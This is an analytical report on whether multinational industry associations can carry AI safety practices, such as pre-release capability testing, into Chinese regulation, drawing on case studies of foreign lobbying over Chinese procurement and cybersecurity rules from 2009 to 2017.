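# Can multinational industry associations carry AI safety norms between rival countries?

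## The associations, the Chinese rule-makers and the practices in question

Industry associations are membership bodies, such as chambers of commerce, trade groups and technical consortia, through which companies act together. Foreign associations have lobbied Chinese regulators for decades, mostly over market access and the cost of compliance, and some Chinese rules changed afterwards. Whether such bodies could also carry AI safety norms between the United States and China is a newer question. A norm here means a safety practice that companies or regulators have come to expect of one another, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release.

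The question comes up because companies in two rival countries, the United States and China, build the most capable AI models. The American models are ahead, though narrowly on some measures. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview by 2.7% on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, according to Fudan University's digest of the 2026 AI Index. In August the Beijing company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3, which outscored Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). The White House was then drafting plans to make other countries pick a side in the AI competition.

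AI safety was on the agenda when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and official talks were to follow. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* argues that, distrust aside, the two leaders' endorsement will do little more than open a channel for talks unless each side has agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow through.

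*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) mentions two commercial reasons for companies in rival countries to keep meeting. They fill complementary places in the same supply chains, and they need their products to work together if they want to keep selling in each other's markets. Neither reason has anything to do with safety, so a safety norm that spread this way would depend on contact that companies maintain for other purposes. The paper also found a lot of academic cooperation on AI between the United States and China, some industry cooperation, and much less between the governments.

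### The associations and who pays for them

A foreign chamber is an association of foreign companies operating in a host country. The American Chamber of Commerce in China, or AmCham China, has its headquarters in Beijing, chapters in five other cities and more than 40 working groups. In April 2026 AmCham China (2026) released the 28th edition of its White Paper, which has 37 chapters and makes more than 100 recommendations to the US and Chinese governments. Over 200 representatives of member companies contributed to it. The chamber's five policy priorities for the year are narrower tariffs and export controls, consistent enforcement of rules, equal treatment for foreign firms, more exchange between the two countries, and stronger domestic demand. AI safety isn't among them, which is consistent with the chamber's stated mission of helping its members succeed in China. The European Union Chamber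 of Commerce in China does similar work for European companies and publishes an annual Position Paper.

Other trade groups lobby from the companies' home countries. The US-China Business Council, in Washington, represents American companies from many sectors that do business with China. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and BSA, the Software Alliance, represent technology and software companies and lobby many governments, including China's.

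Technical consortia write specifications. In the World Wide Web Consortium, which maintains the standards behind web pages, engineers from Google and Apple work alongside engineers from Huawei and Alibaba, because a browser and a website have to agree on a format whatever their makers' governments think of each other. (AI-specific bodies differ a good deal in whether Chinese companies belong to them.)

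Member companies pay for all of these associations, mainly through dues, often with income from events and sponsors on top. They also supply most of the expertise. Typically, working groups of member-company staff draft the positions, the association's permanent staff edit them, and a board answerable to the members approves them. An association's position is therefore roughly whatever its more active members want and the rest can accept. Members can easily agree to ask for an expensive filing to be dropped. An association will ask for every developer to run costly tests on its models only if it has members who already run them or who expect to gain when their competitors have to.

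### How a Chinese rule gets made

The most useful account of the process is Matt Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). It describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. The first is a real-world event, such as the arrival of ChatGPT. Communist Party ideology and Xi Jinping's stated priorities then determine whether it counts as a problem, and what kind. Scholars, think tanks, journalists and corporate lobbyists argue over solutions. Finally, party and state bodies turn some of those ideas into regulatory text. In practice, ideas move back and forth between the layers. Sheehan found no sign that Xi had managed the AI rules personally, and says that officials work out the details after Xi sets the direction.

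The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content, data and generative AI, has done most of the work in the last layer. It brings an issue to the party's Central Committee. Once the Committee approves the issue for regulation, the CAC writes a draft, often with experts from think tanks under other ministries. It then publishes the draft and opens a comment period to anyone. Other ministries co-sign the final version, which gives them a stake in enforcing it.

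The 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms went from draft to final text in four months, the 2022 rule on "deep synthesis" (AI-made images, audio, video and text) in ten, and the 2023 rule on generative AI in about three.

Companies, journalists and academics influence China's AI rules. Tencent brought the term "deep synthesis" into use because it wanted something less alarming than "deepfakes", and regulators adopted it. Regulators added protections for delivery workers to the algorithm rule after journalists and academics documented how scheduling software was putting couriers in danger. The second case matters more here because it put a new obligation on companies, and the push for it came from outside industry.

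Once a rule is final, technical standards usually fill in the detail, as they have for AI labelling. Measures that took effect in September 2025 require visible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead people, plus hidden labels in the file's metadata. A national standard sets out the labelling methods, and the law firm HSF Kramer lists separate practice guides on metadata for text, image, audio and video files.

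These documents come from TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, including many on AI security. It sits under the CAC, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes. Some national standards are mandatory, while TC260's practice guides offer non-binding implementation guidance, as Morrison Foerster explains. Its AI Safety Governance Framework is also non-binding, but Carnegie Endowment reads it as a possible preview of future standards and regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that the second version, from September 2025, contains over 30 measures arranged by stage of a system's life, including the ability to roll back to an earlier version and vulnerability checks on third-party tools. A third version followed in September 2026. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting*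 (2026) reports that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended TC260's AI safety working group in Shanghai in May 2026 and discussed 16 proposed national standards.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) approaches AI through its work on factories, telecoms and software. It co-signed the algorithm and deep synthesis rules, and it supervises the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an influential think tank whose experts have worked with the CAC on AI governance. In August 2026 an MIIT vice minister said that China had drawn up nearly 200 key AI standards and was organising trials of AI ethics review in several cities, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

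Chinese regulators enforce their AI rules, though unevenly. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, they took down more than 3,500 AI products and penalised or closed over 3,700 accounts, according to HSF Kramer. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that the CAC can act against public AI services that have not made the required filing, and that app stores must check compliance before listing a service. Officials' technical knowledge has lagged behind these powers. Sheehan cites a report that in early meetings with companies about their algorithms, CAC officials showed little grasp of the technical details, and company staff fell back on metaphors. A regulator in that position has some use for outside expertise, regardless of who funds it.

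China still has no single AI law. Sheehan expected a draft in late 2023 or 2024. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that in November 2026 an official of the national planning agency promised to speed up work on a comprehensive law, along with safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. In the meantime, China has narrow AI rules on top of its general cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls this a "small-incision" approach. It has a practical advantage for associations, since each new rule brings another draft to comment on.

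### What counts as a safety practice

An AI safety practice is a concrete thing a developer does to reduce harm from AI. One example is testing for dangerous capabilities, in which the developer checks before release whether a model can help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Another is incident reporting. TC260 already has a guide on grading and responding to incidents at generative AI services. *AI Safety in China #23*, by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, covers the guide. Some developers also publish a risk framework, a document in which they commit to particular safeguards if a model crosses a stated threshold.

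Staged release is a fourth example. The developer first gives access to a limited group, often people who defend computer systems, and widens it later. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The practice has a limit for developers who publish their models' weights, the files needed to run and alter a model. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the weights once they were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

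These practices differ from content control, but Chinese rules use the same word for both. *Anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. A chatbot has an *anquan* problem if it repeats a banned political claim or explains how to culture a pathogen. The algorithm rule requires an *anquan* self-assessment mainly because of concern about the algorithm's effect on public opinion. English translators have to choose one word, and readers who see "safety assessment" may wrongly assume that the rule requires a test for dangerous capabilities.

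*Anquan* covers more than safety in the narrower sense. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, found that regulators still focused on information security and content, and that Chinese frontier labs generally treated safety as a matter of compliance. In an interview summarised in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the law professor Zhang Linghan said that Chinese regulation of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, does not require regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Zhang said it relies mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government.

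Xi's speech at the same conference, however, was the first in which he is known to have raised "loss of control" over AI specifically, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, whose contributors added that "controllable" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control. By September the CAC was also warning of loss of control and AI-assisted biological risks, Concordia AI reported. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, but that it ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority for now. So far these concerns appear mostly in speeches, frameworks and evaluations, while the binding rules still mainly cover content, labels, data and user protection.

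If Chinese labs do treat safety as compliance, a practice that no regulator or standard requires will have little influence on them, however many foreign competitors follow it. For the associations, getting a practice into a TC260 document may therefore matter more than getting a Chinese executive to agree with it.

### Loosening, adopting, and four questions

Loosening a rule means getting a requirement dropped, delayed or narrowed, while adopting a practice means that a regulator or company takes up a safety practice that is new to it. People tend to call both "influence", but success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. An association that wants a rule loosened needs the regulator to do less, and can offer its members' investment and hiring in return. Adopting a practice requires somebody to write down what it consists of, pay for it, and check that it happens.

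Four questions help to keep the two apart in any given case:

1. What was asked for?
2. What changed in the text?
3. What else could explain the change?
4. Did the change raise, lower or leave untouched the level of safety?

China loosened its generative AI rule between the April 2023 draft and the final text in July. Chinese companies and scholars had wanted content controls that would not stifle a young industry. The draft would have required providers to ensure that training data and outputs were true and accurate, which no developer of language models could promise. The final text required them to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempted research and development that does not serve the public in mainland China.

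Most claims of influence are hard to support on the third question. ChatGPT had just shown how far ahead American developers were, the party wanted China to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Chinese experts were advising on the revisions. Any of these could help explain the softer text, but a foreign chamber that had asked for one could still have claimed credit. Better evidence would be a change that only the association had asked for, or a final text that reproduces its wording.

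The accuracy duty got weaker, and protection against dangerous capabilities stayed about the same, because neither version required tests for them. The exemption is a bit more worrying. The rule doesn't cover models that a company builds and uses only in-house, so any testing duty that regulators later add to it wouldn't cover them either.

A single revision can also loosen some safety provisions and tighten others, so the fourth question needs a separate answer for each provision. The CAC published draft rules on human-like AI companions in December 2025, and the final version took effect on 15 July 2026. It softened several of the draft's requirements but added parental consent for children under 14 and a ban on virtual partners for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Providers must also pass a security assessment when they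 launch a service or reach a million registered users, among other triggers, according to the University of Cologne's blog on AI regulation. Li (2026) observed in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that some large platforms suspended their role-play features rather than risk a breach.

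## How foreign business groups reach Chinese rule-makers

A foreign association that objects to a Chinese ministry's rule can't ask a court to strike it down. As Horsley explains in *Open government developments in China*, Chinese courts hear challenges only to lower-ranking "regulatory documents", and only when an official has relied on one in a disputed decision. Associations therefore have to rely on persuasion, preferably before the text is final. They mostly work through written comments, annual position papers, closed meetings, Chinese allies, their home governments and the World Trade Organization (WTO). They tend to use several of these at once, so it is hard to tell afterwards which one worked.

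### Written comments

Other Chinese bodies besides the CAC also open their drafts to comment. Since 2015 China's Legislation Law has required the national legislature to publish most draft laws, usually for at least 30 days, and regulations from the State Council (China's cabinet) set the same period for ministries' rules. An association sends the drafting agency comments on particular articles, often with replacement wording, and at best the agency changes those articles.

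In 2019, Horsley found that ministries rarely published a draft more than once, so outsiders usually had no chance to comment on later changes. Regulatory documents had no minimum comment period, and the planning commission gave the public 15 days to comment on one of them. Foreign businesses wanted agencies to explain how they had considered major comments, but the rules didn't require it.

According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Eagle and the Dragon* (2019), most of the Ministry of Commerce's consultations between 2002 and 2016 drew fewer than ten comments, and local governments submitted more comments than companies did.

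Balla, Wan and colleagues (2022) provide the best evidence on what agencies do with comments. In *Notice the Comment?*, they audited the websites of 26 central ministries and 32 local governments, and found 16 that published both the comments they received and their replies. Those 16 had posted 1,233 consultations, dating from 2004 to 2020. The researchers recorded whether the agency replied, how quickly, at what length, how far it agreed and whether it gave reasons.

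Agencies replied in 49% of the consultations. When they took a position, they agreed with all or most of the comments 72% of the time. Central ministries took 42 days longer to reply than local governments, wrote 626 fewer Chinese characters (the average reply had 703) and were less likely to agree. But only two ministries, the Ministry of Transport and the central bank, published enough to enter the sample. The CAC wasn't among the 58 bodies audited, so the study is only indirect evidence about the regulator that matters most for AI.

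Balla and colleagues also studied 653 comments that seven local governments had answered individually. Longer comments got longer replies, and more often got reasons, but they didn't get more agreement. Comments that asked for a specific revision met with more disagreement than those that didn't, and critical comments met with more than friendly ones. Foreign associations write long, specific and critical comments. If ministries behave like these seven governments, an association should expect a careful answer and, quite often, a refusal.

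An agency can also agree with a comment and do nothing about it. Balla and colleagues didn't compare drafts with final texts, and they accept that the replies may be only for show. They cite a study by Yoel Kornreich that made this comparison for a 2008 health care reform and found that the more comments asked for a change to a provision, the more likely the government was to make it. This is encouraging for comment periods in general, but less so for foreign associations, because the number of submissions seems to have mattered in 2008 and an association can send a single submission on behalf of hundreds of companies.

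Foreign groups did claim some success with the Foreign Investment Law of 2019. The 61-day comment period drew 1,399 submissions from 391 people and organisations. In *Rulemaking in China*, Barry cites Anna Ashton of the US-China Business Council, who thought the drafters used none of the foreign groups' wording but altered provisions to include "the spirit of what was proposed". Barry also credits external pressure for a clause that forbids regulators to disclose companies' trade secrets. However, Barry was the council's communications director. The US government was also pressing China over forced technology transfer in trade talks at the time, and the clause may owe more to those talks than to anything an association wrote.

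### Position papers and closed meetings

After publishing an annual position paper, an association's leaders take it to the ministries. On 17 June 2026 AmCham China's chairman and president led a delegation of members to deliver that year's White Paper to senior Chinese officials. The delivery arguably matters more than the paper itself, because it gives the chamber a reason to ask for meetings every year. The format's weakness is that one volume contains so many recommendations that no official has to treat any of them as urgent. The papers are still very useful to anyone studying influence, because they show what an association asked for and when.

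Closed meetings let an association explain a problem in detail and let an official suggest a compromise that neither side would yet put in writing. But the ministry decides whether to hold them and who attends. When foreign companies protested against a procurement scheme in late 2009, the science ministry refused the associations' requests for meetings, according to *Indigenous Innovation* (2009), a US Embassy Beijing cable. The embassy got its own meeting only after much effort, and the ministry switched it to lower-level officials at the last minute. A week later, the ministry did meet some foreign companies.

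Chinese associations have ways to reach officials that foreign ones lack. Wang and Duckett (2023), in *Local lobbying in single-party authoritarian systems*, studied chambers in the city of Tianjin that represent private businesses from other parts of China, using 49 interviews and three weeks of observation between 2011 and 2013. These chambers wrote reports and organised events, much as lobbyists do in democracies. They also helped officials with routine work, helped the Communist Party set up cells in member companies, hired retired officials, and got their leaders into local legislatures and advisory bodies. A foreign chamber can write reports and hire retired officials, but it can't put its chairman in a people's congress.

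Wang and Duckett were arguing against Kennedy's *The Business of Lobbying in China* (2005), which drew on more than 300 interviews with executives, association representatives and officials. Kennedy found that lobbying influenced national policy on taxes, technical standards and intellectual property. He also found that economic circumstances, such as a company's size and ownership and the concentration of its industry, shaped how companies lobbied and what they achieved. Wang and Duckett object that this explanation leaves out political institutions, and they are probably right about local chambers. But their evidence comes from one city with a conservative political culture, whereas Kennedy's covers multinationals lobbying over national policy, which is closer to this report's question.

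Companies can sometimes lobby Chinese officials without an association. Deng Guosheng and Kennedy's 2010 article describes how big businesses and industry associations lobby in contrasting styles. Li and Zhan compared lobbying over environmental crackdowns in several Chinese cities and found that larger enterprises, which have more economic leverage, tended to approach officials directly through their own political connections. If the same holds for foreign companies, an association's requests may come disproportionately from members who can't get a meeting with officials on their own.

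### Chinese allies

Chinese companies sometimes want the same change as foreign ones. For example, they had their own reasons to want the 2023 generative AI rule loosened. In such cases, an association can supply analysis and let the Chinese companies ask for the change, and the regulator can then present it as help for domestic industry. Foreign companies also meet potential allies on some of the committees that write Chinese technical standards. This approach is limited because many rules that hurt foreign companies help their Chinese competitors.

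Ministries can be allies too, because they disagree with one another. The Ministry of Commerce deals with foreign investors and trade negotiators, and has to answer their complaints even about rules that other ministries wrote. An association can give it examples and arguments to use in discussions between ministries, which foreigners don't attend. The ministry sometimes hints at which compromise might pass. But an allied ministry may have less power than the one in charge of the rule, and may settle for less than the association wants.

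### Home governments and the WTO

Associations also take their complaints to Washington, Brussels and Tokyo. They give officials there evidence of commercial harm and a list of questions, which the officials raise with their Chinese counterparts. The most valuable result is a public pledge from a Chinese leader, which can bind ministries that would have ignored a trade group.

*The strange case of pluralist lobbying in a corporatist setting* (Weil, 2018) examines how Western groups choose between lobbying inside China and lobbying abroad, using a large data set of their actions against one set of policies, the "indigenous innovation" rules. Scholars often describe China's system as corporatist, meaning that the state recognises associations and gives them access in return for control over them. Weil hypothesises that Western groups escape part of this control and so stay closer to their members'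 wishes, and that limited access in China pushes them to lobby internationally. Weil nonetheless argues that the Chinese system is receptive to outside influence. The data set is better suited to showing where groups lobby than whether their lobbying changed a rule. China also partly abandoned the rules in question, so the case may make foreign lobbying look more effective than it usually is.

This route depends on the home government wanting the same thing as the companies. That's doubtful for American companies at the moment, since AmCham China's priorities include narrower tariffs and export controls, and Washington imposes many of those. Chinese officials may also treat a commercial complaint as a hostile government's move once that government takes it up.

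Only member governments can bring a case at the WTO, so an association again has to persuade its own government to do so. The government claims that a measure breaks a trade commitment, and a panel rules on the claim. This takes years, and a losing country can block the ruling by appealing, because the WTO has had no functioning appeals body since December 2019. Governments can raise draft technical rules in WTO committees much sooner, but those discussions produce no ruling.

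Many Chinese measures also fall outside China's WTO commitments. Members that haven't joined the Government Procurement Agreement have wide freedom to favour domestic suppliers. China hadn't joined it in 2010, when a finance ministry official defended Chinese preferences to American visitors by comparing them to the US "Buy America" law. The WTO has affected lobbying less directly, through China's promise to consult more on economic policy as a condition of joining. Balla and colleagues therefore expected agencies to be more responsive on economic rules, but found no such difference.

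### The indigenous innovation rules, 2009 to 2011

"Indigenous innovation" was the Chinese government's term for home-grown technology. According to Baden, in *Domestic Innovation and Government Procurement Policies*, a long-term science plan in 2006 introduced the idea that public bodies should favour it in their purchasing. Measures from 2007 gave accredited products a price preference of 5 to 10% where price alone decided a contract. In November 2009 the science ministry, the finance ministry and the planning commission opened applications for a national catalogue of accredited products in six fields, four of them in information technology. To qualify, a product had to have intellectual property owned in China and a trademark first registered there.

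Foreign companies could judge the likely effect from local catalogues. Only two of the 523 products in Shanghai's 2009 catalogue came from companies with foreign investment, and both came from joint ventures under majority Chinese ownership. Some cities' catalogues also excluded Chinese companies from other provinces, which made those companies potential allies for foreign groups. But companies told the US embassy that the Chinese media were presenting the dispute as David against Goliath, and that the local public sympathised with the government.

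On 10 December 2009, 34 industry associations with members in North America, Europe and Asia sent the Chinese government a joint letter urging ministries not to go ahead with the accreditation scheme, according to the law firm Orrick's *"Indigenous Innovation Products Accreditation Program" Excludes Foreign Firms* (2010). On 26 January 2010, 19 US groups wrote to members of the US cabinet. American officials in Beijing that week asked for an end to the link between accreditation and government purchasing, and to accreditation criteria that discriminated against foreign companies. Joint letters later became a standard tool, and 46 groups signed one about cybersecurity rules in 2016.

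During those January meetings, the science ministry said that the November circular would apply only to 2009. In April 2010 the three agencies published a revised draft that appeared to accept foreign intellectual property licensed for use in China and no longer required the trademark to have been first registered there. The product lists and the purchasing preference stayed. In January 2011 President Hu Jintao promised in Washington to separate innovation policy from government purchasing. On 28 June the finance ministry announced that it would revoke three of the 2007 measures, effective 1 July (Mayer Brown, *China Announces the Revocation of Three Key Measures*, 2011). In July the agencies also withdrew the 2006 accreditation rules, and in November the State Council told local governments to halt any measures that still linked innovation policy to government purchasing.

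The science ministry gave the associations some credit for this. Its officials told the Americans that they had limited the circular to 2009 after hearing the concerns of the US government and industry, according to US Embassy Beijing's leaked cable *China Defines Its Terms on Indigenous Innovation* (2010). That is weak evidence, since an official has every reason to present a small concession as a favour to visitors. A planning commission official's complaint in the same week is slightly stronger evidence. The official was angry that an "AmCham-led" letter campaign had bombarded the office and gone public before the commission could manage the issue, which shows that the letters had at least arrived.

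Government pressure seems to better explain the large change, the end of the purchasing preference. Associated Press (2011) reported that Chinese officials had agreed to the repeal during Hu's visit, and Fox Business' *China eases government procurement rules after U.S. pressure* linked it to a further promise in May, after repeated complaints from the Obama administration. Associations contributed to that pressure too. More than 30 representatives of companies and associations had met embassy staff in December 2009 to plan next steps. In Beijing the American delegation cited the 19 groups' letter and put industry's detailed questions to the science ministry. The embassy intended to keep pushing companies to engage with Chinese agencies. Government and industry were part of the same campaign, so nobody can cleanly divide the credit between them.

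The repeal may have other explanations. *'Discriminatory' govt procurement rules scrapped* (Ding and Lan, 2011), an article in the state-owned *China Daily*, reported experts' view that it showed China's determination to keep opening up and to treat foreign companies equally. The government also gave up little by repealing the rules, since it still had subsidies, tax breaks and many informal ways to favour Chinese technology.

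The informal ways seem to have mattered. By May 2014, 12 provinces had issued no measures to carry out the central government's pledges, according to the US-China Business Council's *Status Report* (2014), and the council had found seven new local rules that restored the link after the State Council had banned it. In the council's 2012 survey, 85% of member companies had seen no improvement in their opportunities to sell to Chinese government bodies. That survey came early, but it suggests that the associations got the written rules changed without gaining their members many more sales.

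The rules only decided who got contracts, so they did not affect anyone's safety. The council tracked local rules for years because its members were losing sales. If a regulator adopted an AI testing requirement and developers ignored it, no company would lose sales as obviously, so an association would have much less reason to keep checking.

### Argument, leverage or an existing ally

There are three common explanations for why foreign groups sometimes succeed: they bring information and good arguments that officials lack, they have economic leverage because their members can invest, hire or leave, or a Chinese faction already wanted the change and the foreign request gave it an occasion to act. If success depends mostly on leverage, associations can't do much for AI safety practices, since no company is going to threaten to leave China because its rules require too little testing. Argument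 and existing allies are more promising, as some Chinese officials already share the worries behind such practices.

In the procurement case, the best evidence that argument influenced the rules concerns trademarks. In December 2009 companies told the US embassy that a trademark is a branding tool and has little to do with innovation. In January 2010 a science ministry official gave much the same reason, saying that the ministry would ease the trademark rule because it didn't promote innovation. The April draft dropped the requirement of first registration, though this was also an easy concession.

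Evidence of leverage is harder to find. The European Chamber warned three ministers in December 2009 that the scheme was "sullying" China's image as a place to invest. In April 2011 it accused China of protectionism, according to IndustryWeek's *China Opens Up Lucrative Government Procurement Market*. But companies such as GE, Microsoft and Cummins told the US embassy that they feared for their business in China, which is roughly the opposite of threatening to leave. Kennedy's findings, and those of Li and Zhan, suggest that a company's economic weight affects how it lobbies, but it isn't clear that an association can use its members' weight on their behalf.

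The commerce ministry looks like the existing ally. In January 2010 its officials told the Americans that they fully understood the problem and blamed the science ministry. One of them, He Ning, asked whether separating accreditation from purchasing would solve it. The Americans replied that the criteria had to change as well. A year later Hu promised the separation He Ning had asked about. That is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the commerce ministry would have prevailed without foreign pressure. The finance ministry was still defending the preference the week He Ning asked his question, and it took 17 more months to repeal it.

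Plausibly, argument led to the trademark change, government pressure led to the repeal, and the commerce ministry helped decide what form the repeal took. But one case can't settle the general question, particularly one that researchers and business groups remember because something changed.

Failed requests would be more useful than successful ones for telling whether foreign business groups succeed through argument, leverage or Chinese allies. If argument works, a small association with a good case should do about as well as a large one, and officials should repeat its reasons when they revise the text. If leverage works, success should depend on how much members invest in the sector, and the same request should stop working once Chinese competitors can replace them. If a Chinese ally is necessary, a ministry or Chinese company should be on record as wanting the change before the foreigners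 asked, and requests without one should mostly fail, however good or well funded. Position papers could be used to test these explanations, because associations repeat unmet requests in them from year to year. A researcher could follow each recommendation until it succeeded or disappeared, and note who else in China was asking for it at the time.

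## The cybersecurity rules of 2014 to 2017

Between 2014 and 2017, foreign associations opposed three sets of Chinese rules on information technology. In 2015, regulators suspended rules on what technology banks could buy, and the legislature removed the most contested clauses from a Counterterrorism Law. In 2016, the legislature passed a Cybersecurity Law that kept most of what the associations disliked. The associations used similar arguments each time, so the different results help show what else mattered. These disputes are also closer to AI safety than the procurement case, because the associations claimed that the rules would make Chinese networks less secure.

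### The bank technology rules

In September 2014 the China Banking Regulatory Commission (CBRC), the planning commission and two ministries told banks to make 75% of their information technology "secure and controllable" by 2019. From 2015 banks had to raise the share by at least 15% a year and spend at least 5% of their IT budgets on research into such technology, according to KPMG's *Cyber Security and the Impact on Banks in China* (2015). A second circular in December set requirements for 68 subcategories of the equipment, software and services that banks buy. Some suppliers would have to file their source code with the CBRC. Schaub (2015), a lawyer at King & Wood Mallesons, wrote that suppliers would also have to set up research centres in China.

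The regulators had security reasons for the rules. Schaub thought that Edward Snowden's disclosures about PRISM, an American surveillance programme, had partly prompted them by showing how exposed Chinese banks were through their foreign suppliers. KPMG also lists the worry that a bank might lose maintenance and upgrades if a foreign supplier stopped serving it. That looks more plausible now than it did in 2015, since Washington restricted American sales to Huawei in 2019. But Schaub also suspected that the government wanted to build up Chinese IT companies, and expected Huawei and Alibaba to take business from IBM.

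American technology groups wrote to the Chinese government on 28 January 2015. On 4 February the US Chamber of Commerce and 16 other American lobbies asked Secretary of State John Kerry and US Trade Representative Michael Froman to act, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. businesses ask White House to help on China cybersecurity rules*. On 12 February the CBRC softened the December circular. It made source-code filing negotiable, relaxed the requirement to share intellectual property, and told banks they didn't necessarily need to consider a product's nationality.

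European associations wrote to six European commissioners on 25 February. On 13 April, a group of 31 associations, mostly American, European and Japanese, wrote to the Communist Party's leading group on cyberspace. Their letter, published by the American business council USCIB (2015), asked for a written public notice suspending the rules, followed by a formal consultation. The regulators suspended the December circular the same day, so this letter can't have been the cause of the suspension.

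Chinese banks probably had more to do with the suspension. In the notice, the regulators attributed it to proposals from banks and "related parties", according to a Reuters report in the Gulf Times. The banks ran critical operations on IBM servers and Oracle databases, and had tested Chinese equipment mostly on less important work. Gene Cao, an analyst at Forrester, said the banks would take the blame if domestic equipment failed. BOFIT (2015), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reported that Chinese banks feared the rules would significantly weaken their data security.

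The CBRC also faced criticism from within the Chinese government. On 16 April Zhao Zeliang, who ran the CAC's network security department, told a few foreign associations that parts of the circular didn't fit China's national principles and positions. One of them, the United States Information Technology Office (USITO), reported this in *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended*. The US government was also applying pressure. Premier Li Keqiang told the US Commerce Secretary, Penny Pritzker, about the suspension in person on the day of the notice, which suggests that the Chinese government wanted the US to see it as a concession.

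The associations most plausibly deserve credit for the February changes, which came about two weeks after the first letter. The changes dealt with source code, intellectual property and nationality, which mattered far more to foreign suppliers than to Chinese banks. The banks and the American government probably had more influence on the suspension, although Washington was acting partly at the associations' request.

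The suspension had limited effect. The 31 associations complained that banks were still buying in line with the rules. Schaub had reported that foreign suppliers received significantly fewer orders from Chinese banks in 2014, before the detailed requirements existed. The CBRC later asked Western technology companies for their views on a new version, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The policy also spread to other sectors. A State Council plan in September 2015 set a 2020 timetable for "secure and controllable" products in critical departments, and the insurance and e-commerce sectors were pursuing similar policies, according to the US Trade Representative's *2016 China Report to Congress*.

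### The Counterterrorism Law

The draft Counterterrorism Law of late 2014 went further than the bank rules. It would have required telecom and internet companies to build technical interfaces for the authorities into their products, file their encryption keys with the government, and keep servers and user data in China. Encryption keys unlock scrambled data, so anyone who obtains a service's keys can read what its users store or send.

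In an interview in early March 2015, President Obama called for changes to the draft and said he had raised it directly with Xi (The Star, 2015). The legislature's spokeswoman, Fu Ying, replied that the law would not affect technology companies' legitimate interests (Fortune, *China tells U.S. tech*, 2015). News came in mid-March that the legislature had suspended the draft's third reading (Akin Gump, *USTR Report Highlights Trade Concerns with China's Banking Opinions*). In September, Obama and Xi agreed that cybersecurity rules for commercial sectors should be narrowly tailored and non-discriminatory, and that neither country would make companies hand over technology as a condition of doing business (The White House, *FACT SHEET*, 2015).

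The legislature passed the law on 27 December without the clauses on key filing, pre-installed interfaces and local storage, according to USITO's *China Counter-Terrorism Law Takes Effect*. The law kept a duty to give the police and state security bodies technical interfaces and help with decryption. Bissell (2015), in *What China's Anti-Terrorism Legislation Actually Says*, worked from the Chinese text and found it unclear what that help would involve. Orrick (2016) thought such interfaces could be "tantamount to back doors", meaning hidden ways into a system.

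Government pressure is the most likely explanation. Obama had complained about key filing and back doors, the third reading was suspended within weeks, and the legislature dropped both requirements. There is little evidence that the associations contributed separately. Their February letter had asked Washington to act against a whole group of Chinese technology policies, but encryption keys would have alarmed American officials anyway. The drafters also gave up little by dropping local storage, because the draft Cybersecurity Law already had its own storage requirement.

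### The Cybersecurity Law: requests and results

The legislature published the first draft of the Cybersecurity Law in July 2015. Its stated purpose was to maintain "cyberspace sovereignty" (Segal, *China's New Cybersecurity Law*), broadly a state's right to control the internet within its own borders. A second draft followed in July 2016. The law firm Covington (2016) found that it made significant changes but kept many of the provisions that had worried multinationals, especially technology companies.

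The US-China Business Council (2016) sent the legislature comments on particular articles on 4 August, the last day of the comment period. It welcomed the drafters' decisions, made since the first draft, to exclude internet addresses from the definition of personal information and to simplify the definition of a network operator. It also asked for many other changes, including an explicit right for foreign companies to help write standards (TC260 opened to some of them that year).

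Six days later, shortly before China hosted the G20 summit, 46 groups wrote to Premier Li. The signatories included AmCham China, BSA, and insurers' associations from Britain and Mexico. In the letter, which the US-China Business Council published, they objected to security reviews of technology products and to requirements to store data locally, retain it, and share it with the authorities. They made the same complaints about pending rules on insurers' IT systems.

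The legislature adopted the law on 7 November 2016. The table compares the main requests from the letter and the council's comments with the results. "Critical infrastructure" is short for the law's "critical information infrastructure", meaning networks and systems whose failure could seriously harm national security, the economy or the public.

| Request in August 2016 | Law adopted in November 2016 | What followed |
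|---|---|---|
| Drop the requirement to store data in China | Kept for operators of critical infrastructure | A draft rule extended it to all network operators in April 2017, and a revision dropped the extension in May |
| Define critical infrastructure narrowly before the law takes effect | No precise definition | Scope still unclear in June 2017 |
| Remove security reviews and product checks, or explain them in detail | Reviews kept | The CAC set out the procedure in its Cybersecurity Review Measures |
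| Limit data sharing and help for the police | Duties kept | Duties took effect with the law |
| Delay the law until the details are public | Start date of 1 June 2017 | The law started on time, and a draft rule gave companies until the end of 2018 on data transfers |

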